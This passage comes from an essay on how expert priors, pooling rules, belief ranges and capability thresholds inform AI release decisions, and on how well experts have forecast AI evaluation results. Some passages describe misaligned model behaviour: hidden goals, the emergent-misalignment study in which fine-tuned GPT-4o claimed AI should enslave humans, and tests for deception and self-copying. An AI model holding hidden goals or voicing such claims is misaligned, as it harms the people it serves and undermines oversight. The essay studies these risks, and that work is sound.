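| 60% | 0.632 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.947 | 1.1% |

With the least sensitive test, a clean result persuades almost nobody who wasn't already willing to release the model. A company could publish this table without asking anyone for a prior, and readers could find the entry that matches their own views. They would need a view on how sensitive the test is as well as how likely the model is to be dangerous, which is an advantage if people mainly disagree about the test.

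More clean results or a looser limit would raise the tipping point. Three independent clean results from the sensitive test would raise it to 24%, high enough to include the reviewer's prior. If the company instead accepted a 5% probability of danger, one clean result would satisfy anyone whose prior was below about 14%.

It is also easier for experts to judge whether their probability is above or below 3.1% than to choose an exact number. An expert who can't decide between 10% and 30% can still confidently object to the release, since both are above 3.1%. If an expert is unsure between 2% and 5%, more thought or another test would be worthwhile.

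### Someone's prior still decides

Advocates of pooling can reasonably reply that a table of tipping points doesn't settle whether to release the model. An official who approves the release after one clean result from the sensitive test acts as if the right prior were below 3.1%.

Giving the decision to the most worried expert doesn't avoid the problem, because the decision then depends on one person's prior. Someone who starts at 90% would need six independent clean results from the sensitive test, or 126 from the insensitive one, to meet the 1% limit. If the expert with the highest prior has a veto, critics have a reason to exaggerate and developers have a reason to keep critics off the panel. If only experts with "reasonable" priors can veto, someone must decide which priors are reasonable. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same difficulty, since its worst case depends on which partial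 description of the prior the assessor accepts.

Still, a prior can be chosen openly without averaging the experts' priors. Spiegelhalter and colleagues thought sceptical priors especially suitable for regulators assessing new drugs. An AI regulator could announce before testing that a developer's evidence must satisfy someone who starts with a prior of 10%, and defend that figure as a standard of proof. The figure wouldn't have to represent anybody's belief, and the developer would know how sensitive its tests had to be.

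The tipping point can also show when the choice of pooling rule matters. In the running example, the linear pool (10.5%) and the logarithmic pool (4.8%) are both above the tipping point of 3.1%, so either rule would delay the release after one clean result, and the panel doesn't need to agree on which to use. With a limit of 5%, the tipping point would be 14%, above both pools, and the release would go ahead under either rule. With a limit of 2%, the tipping point would be about 6.1%, between the two pools, so the decision would depend on the rule.

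## The case against probabilities for AI risk

An expert needs some grounds for judging whether a danger's probability is above or below a tipping point of 3.1%. The most sceptical critics doubt that anyone has such grounds for the worst AI dangers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes this argument at length. They reissued the essay in 2026, when "P(doom)" (the probability of doom) had become a mainstream term. That September, according to the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

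### Three sources for a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable class. People have proposed the extinction of other animals and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither indicates whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

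Another way is to calculate from a model. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Physics and nuclear test data give a rough idea of how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Harford describes a new project that borrows part of this approach. Its AI forecasters predict losses from AI ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population, since the smaller losses are observable and might reveal something about the larger ones. But titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

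That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants' written reasons contained plenty of speculation and almost no quantitative models.

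A good track record can sometimes replace an explanation, but not for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score to reliably show who was better, or about a trillion for the Brier score. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough for the logarithmic score, but that is still more than any panel will ever make.

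Critics mainly worry that a guess will be misused once it is expressed as a number. Most risk figures people see come from tested methods, so they give untested figures the same respect. Policymakers then turn the number back into a vague impression. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Using the number in a calculation may be worse, because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could justify halting AI development, and the whole case would then depend on the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

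### How far the objection reaches

This objection applies to particular estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept expected-utility calculations for biological risks but reject them for extinction caused by AI. They also endorse forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark scores, because the outcomes become known and forecasters can build a relevant track record.

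Predictions of evaluation results fall within this exemption, provided the panel defines the result clearly. The critics warn against reading too much into the result. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Similarly, an expert can reasonably forecast how many novices will finish a laboratory trial, but that forecast isn't an estimate of how many attacks will follow.

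Among hypotheses about a model, those about dangerous capabilities have a fair reference class in earlier models and trials, but those about hidden goals have none. A developer's failed attempts to create a hidden goal on purpose are some evidence, but it would be difficult to use them to justify 1% rather than 5%. Much of the critics' objection therefore applies to the developer's 1% and the reviewer's 20% when the danger is a hidden goal.

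One complaint about P(doom) doesn't apply to the probability that a finished model already has a hidden goal, because whether it has one doesn't depend on how people respond. A reader of the original essay pointed out that the probability of catastrophe does depend on what people do to prevent it. If everyone expects to deflect an approaching asteroid, the probability of impact is low, but people still need to deflect it.

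Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns public policy, so they also allow for companies and other private decision-makers to use forecasts of extinction. But a company that releases a dangerous model exposes people who had no say in the decision. If citizens can demand a justification for a government restriction, they can presumably also demand one when a company puts them at risk.

### Chance and ignorance

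Lohn (2026) proposes a different remedy in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He keeps the numbers but asks experts to report how much they don't know.

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Before the next roll, you could give three different figures for a star:

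- 1/6, because you know of one side with a star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim.
- 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack a star. He calls this Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim.
- 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. This is an ordinary estimate of probability, and it assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

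Chance determines which side of the die lands face up, but your uncertainty about what is on the hidden sides comes from ignorance. If you turned the die over to see them, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number. Lohn thinks far more of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance than from chance. In one study, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure describes the simulations well, but experts still don't know how much real leaders would defer to a model's advice.

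The mathematics comes from work by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. An expert divides one unit of confidence between certainty that the claim is true (C), certainty that it is false (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. An expert who gives a catastrophe a probability of 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], if they know the odds, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if they know almost nothing. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, so a policymaker would want to know which one the expert means.

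A Bayesian can answer that the spread of a distribution already records ignorance about a rate. That doesn't work for a single true-or-false claim, so the extra figures are most useful there. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests a simpler version, in which an evaluator replaces "a 40% chance" with "between 25% and 50%". It also describes how a separate statement about the strength of the evaluator's knowledge can help decision-makers judge whether to gather more data.

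Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence for the danger is and how strong the evidence against it is.

### A dangerous capability as a range

Suppose the reviewer gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that a model lets novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Lohn shows how an analyst can discount this answer for the reviewer's limited knowledge. If the analyst considers the reviewer 30% reliable on this subject, the weight for the hypothesis (C) is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, the weight against it (N) is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the remaining 0.70 is ignorance. Belief equals C, which is 6%, and Plausibility equals C plus ignorance, which is 76%.

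The same discount turns the developer's 1% into a range from 0.3% to about 70%. The developer's and the reviewer's probabilities differed by a factor of 20, but their ranges mostly overlap. If the analyst is right about the 30%, their disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty they share.

The company now runs a test. One way to update a range is to treat its ends as the lowest and highest reasonable priors and apply Bayes' rule to each. This fits the account in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), where a belief function corresponds to a set of probability distributions and a wider set means more uncertainty. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility can't always serve as bounds on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined conflicting experts, but with one expert and one yes-or-no claim they can. Using the sensitive and insensitive tests from the earlier example, the reviewer's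 range becomes:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 6% | 76% |
| Clean result, sensitive test | 2% | 50% |
| Clean result, insensitive test | 5.7% | 75% |
| Alarm, sensitive test | 47% | 98% |
| Alarm, insensitive test | 11% | 86% |

If the company will release the model only when the probability of danger is below 5%, an alarm from either test rules out release, because even the lowest probability is then above 5%. A clean result from the sensitive test leaves the decision open, because the probabilities then range from 2% to 50%. Bringing the whole range below 5% would take four independent clean results from the sensitive test, or 76 from the insensitive one.

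A result can even widen the range. An alarm from the insensitive test widens it from 70 percentage points to 75. An expert who claims total ignorance, with a range from 0% to 100%, can never learn anything this way, because Bayes' rule leaves both ends unchanged whatever the test shows.

Supporters of ranges can fairly argue that an analysis should show when the evidence doesn't settle a decision, but somebody still has to decide. Acting on the highest figure would block almost any new model. Philippe Smets proposed turning the triplet back into one probability by dividing the ignorance equally among the possibilities. This gives 6% + 35% = 41% for the reviewer and about 35% for the developer, who began at 1%. Nearly all of the developer's figure comes from the equal split, which amounts to a 50% prior for everything the developer doesn't know. The result also depends on how the panel lists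 the possibilities. If it lists two kinds of danger and one kind of safety, danger receives two-thirds of the ignorance and the reviewer's figure rises to 53%.

Combining experts' Beliefs is no easier than combining their probabilities. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has some evidence for the danger and none against it. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under Dempster's rule, which rescales the figures to remove the conflict between the experts, and 3% under Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

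### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can avoid stating a probability of danger by committing to a rule before the test, such as "if the model can do this, we will not release it without stronger safeguards". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such capability thresholds as the most common approach in AI companies' safety frameworks, and recommends making them specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

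People who disagree about the probability of a risk might still agree on a threshold for action. A developer who puts the risk at 1% and a reviewer who puts it at 20% might both accept a rule that delays release if the model succeeds in five runs out of 50, and anyone can check whether it did. Real thresholds are often much vaguer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. They also object that a capability test doesn't measure how likely or how severe the resulting harm would be.

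Other industries set limits on the risk itself. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) regards such limits as more principled than capability thresholds, but considers estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases. It recommends that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Release decisions would then depend less directly on the unreliable estimates, but those estimates would still influence which capabilities are considered too dangerous.

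### The prior inside the rule

Suppose that a dangerous model would complete a task in 20% of runs and a harmless one in 2%, and that the runs are independent. The company will run the task 50 times and delay release if the number of successes reaches a cut-off. As in the earlier example, a delay costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model costs 20, so the company should delay when the probability of danger is above 5%, which means odds above 1/19. The likelihood ratio for k successes is

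(0.20/0.02)^k × (0.80/0.98)^(50 − k)

This is about 0.07 for three successes, 0.88 for four and 10.8 for five. Delay is the better choice when the prior odds multiplied by this ratio are above 1/19, so each cut-off is right only for people whose priors fall within a certain range:

| Fewest successes that delay release | Priors for which this is the best cut-off |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42% to 90% |
| 4 | 5.6% to 42% |
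| 5 | 0.5% to 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.04% to 0.5% |

The reviewer, whose prior is 20%, should want a cut-off of four successes, and the developer, whose prior is 1%, should want five. They can argue about whether four successes are alarming without mentioning their priors, even though they disagree because their priors differ. A cut-off can also hide a judgement about how harmful a dangerous release would be. Someone with the reviewer's prior could defend a cut-off of five by valuing that harm at less than about 5.5 units instead of 20.

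Testers also rely on a prior when they decide they have searched enough. Suppose a team is looking for a way around a model's safeguards, and each ten hours of work has a 50% chance of finding one if it exists. After 40 fruitless hours, someone who started at 50% should still think there is about a 6% chance that one exists, while someone who started at 90% should think there is a 36% chance. To get below 5%, the first person needs 50 hours and the second needs 80, so a rule that simply requires 50 hours of searching implicitly uses the first person's prior.

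Deciding whether a threshold has been met sometimes requires a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". It had not observed the doubling in its current models. A day earlier, in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of research. But an outsider can't check the filing's claim against a test score, and the filing's wording gives no probability that an outsider could later compare with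 events.

### What words conceal

Defenders of probabilities think the critics also estimate probabilities, but express them in words. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates of AI risk and that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, asked "what range?" and "by how much?" in her reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. A reader of the original essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. These are fair questions. Planning for a range of estimates requires deciding where the range ends, and claiming that a policy raises a risk requires comparing the probability with and without the policy.

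Words are a poor substitute for numbers because readers attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. Numbers are also easier to revise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because they let people update an expert's prior as evaluation results arrive. The critics can answer that updating does little to improve a prior that nobody can justify, particularly when the evaluations are weak.

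An example in Hickman's essay gives some support to both sides. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Even someone who works in forecasting made this mistake, which supports the critics' view that people handle tiny probabilities badly. But nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead of numbers.

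## How well experts have predicted AI test results

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction but accept forecasts of test results, because the results eventually become known. Enough results are now known to check the forecasts. If people who study AI closely can predict test results, their priors contain information worth using. Otherwise, a developer's estimate of 1% and a reviewer's estimate of 20% may depend more on who made them than on the model.

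In biology in 2025, experts made large mistakes in both directions. They overestimated how much AI would help people, and they expected it to reach certain test scores years later than it did.

### Seventy-seven forecasts of a laboratory trial

The best-documented case is the virology trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology. In August 2025, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about collecting predictions before the results came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the resulting survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

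Most of the 153 novices were undergraduates. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would finish all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| | Without language models | With language models | Ratio |
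|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

So few people finished that luck could account for some of the error. If the true success rate without language models had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer of the 76 people in that group finishing, so that forecast may have been reasonable. The 27% forecast for the group with language models was too high, since at that rate the chance of four or fewer of the 77 people finishing is about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance is about 0.4%.

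The superforecasters came closest on both success rates. The virologists did worst, mainly because they thought nearly a third of beginners could do the work unaided. But their two median forecasts imply the smallest proportional benefit from the models, and they may have been the most accurate about that. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the doubling that the other forecasters expected.

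We can conclude little from this survey about which kind of expert to ask. Parry and colleagues tested four comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts at random, the superforecasters gave the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the samples. That is decent evidence about the order of the groups, but only in one survey about one trial.

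The forecasters may also have judged the models correctly but misjudged how people would use them. According to a co-author's account of the trial, published by METR, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them work out what was going wrong. Between the second week and the eighth, novices with access to the models came to think the models helped less, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

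### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the danger that motivates such a trial, which is the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

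A change this small is reasonable, even though the result surprised most of them, because an outbreak requires much more than three laboratory tasks and many routes to one don't involve novices or AI. The change is also small enough that it matters which forecasters are counted. The write-up's main text gives 0.3% as the first median for all 77 people, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2% for the full group and 0.3% only for the 65 who returned.

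The forecasters then considered hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the group with language models succeeded and only 5% of the other group did, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%. Conditional forecasts like these are useful because they commit people to a reaction before anyone knows the result. Someone who says that a fivefold uplift would double the risk can't easily dismiss one later as unimportant.

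Active Site had wanted the forecasters to state beforehand how each possible result would change their views. Comparing each person's stated reaction to a result near 5% with their actual change after the real 5.2% would have shown whether they reacted as they had predicted, but Parry and colleagues report no such comparison. The closest substitute is that forecasters who imagined a 5% success rate gave a median outbreak risk of 0.3%, and after the real result they gave 0.2%. These medians are close, but the imagined trial used newer models, and medians can match even if most individuals reacted quite differently from how they had predicted.

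Opinions about the outbreak risk also became much more alike in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that they converged because the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Since the forecasters saw both, nobody can tell which mattered more. If the result persuaded them, the convergence shows that evaluations can settle disagreements about risk, but they may only have been conforming to the group's median. The loss of the twelve people who dropped out may also have increased the agreement, if their views were unusual. A later survey could separate the effect of the result from that of the forecasts by showing half the panel the result alone.

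Forecasters now expect the group with language models to reach 7% if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, even though chance alone would typically move the result of a trial this size by about three points. After guessing 20 points too high, the forecasters may now be relying too heavily on one result from mid-2025 models.

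### Abilities that arrived early

A few months before the Active Site forecasts, another panel made the opposite mistake. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when language models would reach various abilities and how each ability would change the risk of an epidemic. Most experts expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

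One of the listed abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's paper, adds that models had probably also reached a second listed ability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

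This mattered because the experts had also made conditional forecasts. Their median annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. For one consistent person, the first figure has to be an average over the possibilities:

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

where c is the probability that a model has the ability in time to matter, and r is the risk if none does. Since r can't be negative, c can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. A person with these figures who learns that a model already has the ability should multiply their estimate by five.

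The later Active Site panel made its forecasts after o3 had passed the virology test, but its median for a similar disaster in the same year was still 0.3%. The comparison with the earlier panel is loose because the panels and their definitions differed. Safeguards could also explain why the estimate had not risen. The 2025 experts thought that safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back to about 0.4% even if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, and some companies had added safeguards by the time of the second survey. But experts may also have given the test too much importance when they thought a pass was far off, and less once a model had passed it.

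The results of the two biology surveys are compatible because they covered different abilities. Experts underestimated what a model could answer, but overestimated what beginners could do with the answers. A panel's record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence of how accurately it will forecast uplift, even within virology. An organiser who raised the Active Site forecasts because experts had underestimated AI in the earlier survey would have made them less accurate.

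In an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, deception and copying themselves to other computers. They also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, to predict when models would reach high scores on the tests. The design was good because the tests already existed, so the forecasters could see exactly what they were predicting. It was also an early case of a developer publishing outsiders' expectations alongside its own results. However, checking the predicted dates requires someone to keep running the same tests, and companies tend to replace tests that have become too easy for their models.

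### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while 34 economists predicted a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI.

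The experts had a detailed description of the study and a weak financial incentive to be accurate. Most could earn $50 minus $50 times the square of their error in predicting the ratio of working times with and without AI. An error of 0.1 cost them 50 cents, and an error of 0.5 cost $12.50. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule wasn't strictly proper, because the payment couldn't fall below zero. Better incentives might have made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but they probably wouldn't have led the experts to predict a slowdown instead of a speedup.

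The programmers knew their own work well enough to tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. They were wrong only about the difference AI would make. Uplift trials measure that difference, so being an expert in the task may not help much in predicting the results.

Even after doing the tasks, the programmers wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A guess that AI would make no difference would have been more accurate than the median or average forecast in both this trial and the laboratory trial, but very inaccurate on the virology test.

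The original forecast of a 24% cut in working time may have described the tools of 2026 better than those of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers (METR, 2026). For the ten who had taken part in the first study, it estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, it estimated a 4% cut. The true effect is probably larger, because many programmers refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR considers the data unreliable for this reason.

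Asking people how much AI has already helped them is cheaper than running a trial, but their answers are hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It now recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, and ask about value instead of speed.

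In November 2026, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

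METR knew well that people overestimate how much AI helps them, but this time it underestimated that help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### A misalignment result that experts didn't expect

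These forecasts all concern capabilities. For misalignment, there is very little to score. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then answered some questions unrelated to code with disturbing claims, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of answers to a small set of selected questions and about 6% of answers to a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

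Before publishing, the researchers showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. Mixing them in was a sensible precaution, because people who know a result is true often decide they expected it all along. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the Nature version of the research, states that as far as its authors know, nobody had predicted such behaviour.

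The survey gives some reason to distrust experts' priors on misalignment, but the evidence is limited. It measured surprise, and "highly surprising" could mean a probability of 10% or one in a thousand, so nobody can use it to score the experts' accuracy. The researchers also ran the survey because they had found something odd, whereas a fair test of experts' judgement would include the many experiments that turned out as everyone expected, which people rarely publish.

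The larger difficulty is that no one had stated the hypothesis before these experiments, so no panel would have had a reason to ask whether training a model on insecure code makes it hostile to people. A panel could reserve some probability for "a kind of misalignment not on this list", but its members would have little to base that figure on.

### Short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction

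Karger and colleagues describe a tournament on threats to humanity that was designed to test whether good short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about long-term risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If one group were clearly more accurate on questions with known answers, a decision-maker would have some reason to prefer its figure.

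By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the average probabilities they had given in 2022 to what then happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
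| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives a likelihood ratio for each outcome, between about 2 and 4 in favour of the experts. The four outcomes plainly aren't independent, since they all happened because language models improved faster than people expected. Together they may be little more evidence than one outcome alone. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better only if the outcomes were independent.

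On other subjects, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured a tiny fraction of what either group had predicted. The experts had expected rapid change in every field, and their AI forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters'.

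Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large gain that supports pooling. But the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, and even the pooled forecasts didn't beat the trend formula. A panel that wants to know whether its experts add anything should score such a formula alongside them.

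The correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term dangers were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the Active Site survey, the best forecasters gave a lower outbreak risk than the whole panel (0.18% versus 0.3%), but the difference is small and doesn't change this conclusion much.

Predicting a test score, which requires a sense of trends, may have little to do with predicting extinction, which requires a view about what powerful systems would do. The 38 questions, many of them about climate and weapons, may also be too few to reveal a connection. A simpler explanation is that people who disagreed about the danger made almost the same forecasts, as with the insensitive test in the earlier example. Forecasts can show whether worried or unworried people are more accurate only on questions where the two groups' predictions differ,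 and a later adversarial collaboration on AI risk looked for such questions.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability, and the experts gave it 9%.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

Language models can now make these forecasts. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model inside a program that takes it through a long research process, splitting a question among several copies and collecting sources. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one example, in which FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would be halved by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated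 between 5% and 10%.

AI systems caught up with skilled human forecasters faster than expected. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled humans on ForecastBench, a continually renewed set of questions. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the site's summer tournament. An AI won it on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

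A tournament of about fifty questions involves a lot of luck, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the recent results to exhibition matches. Still, AI forecasters now do at least as well as the best humans on ordinary questions about politics, economics and science, so a panel that leaves them out loses a capable and inexpensive member.

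AI systems are weaker at forecasting the questions that matter most for evaluations, including conditional ones, such as how likely an outbreak would be if a trial found a fivefold uplift. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. These experts weren't willing to guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person.

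Conditional questions are easy to confuse with causal ones. A trial that found a large uplift would also be a sign of stronger AI models in general, and the risk of an outbreak might rise for reasons unrelated to novices in laboratories. Bayes' rule uses everything the result indicates about the risk, so someone updating a prior should include those other reasons. Deciding whether to block laboratory advice requires isolating the causal effect of that advice. The institute is studying how well AI systems distinguish the two kinds of question by having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

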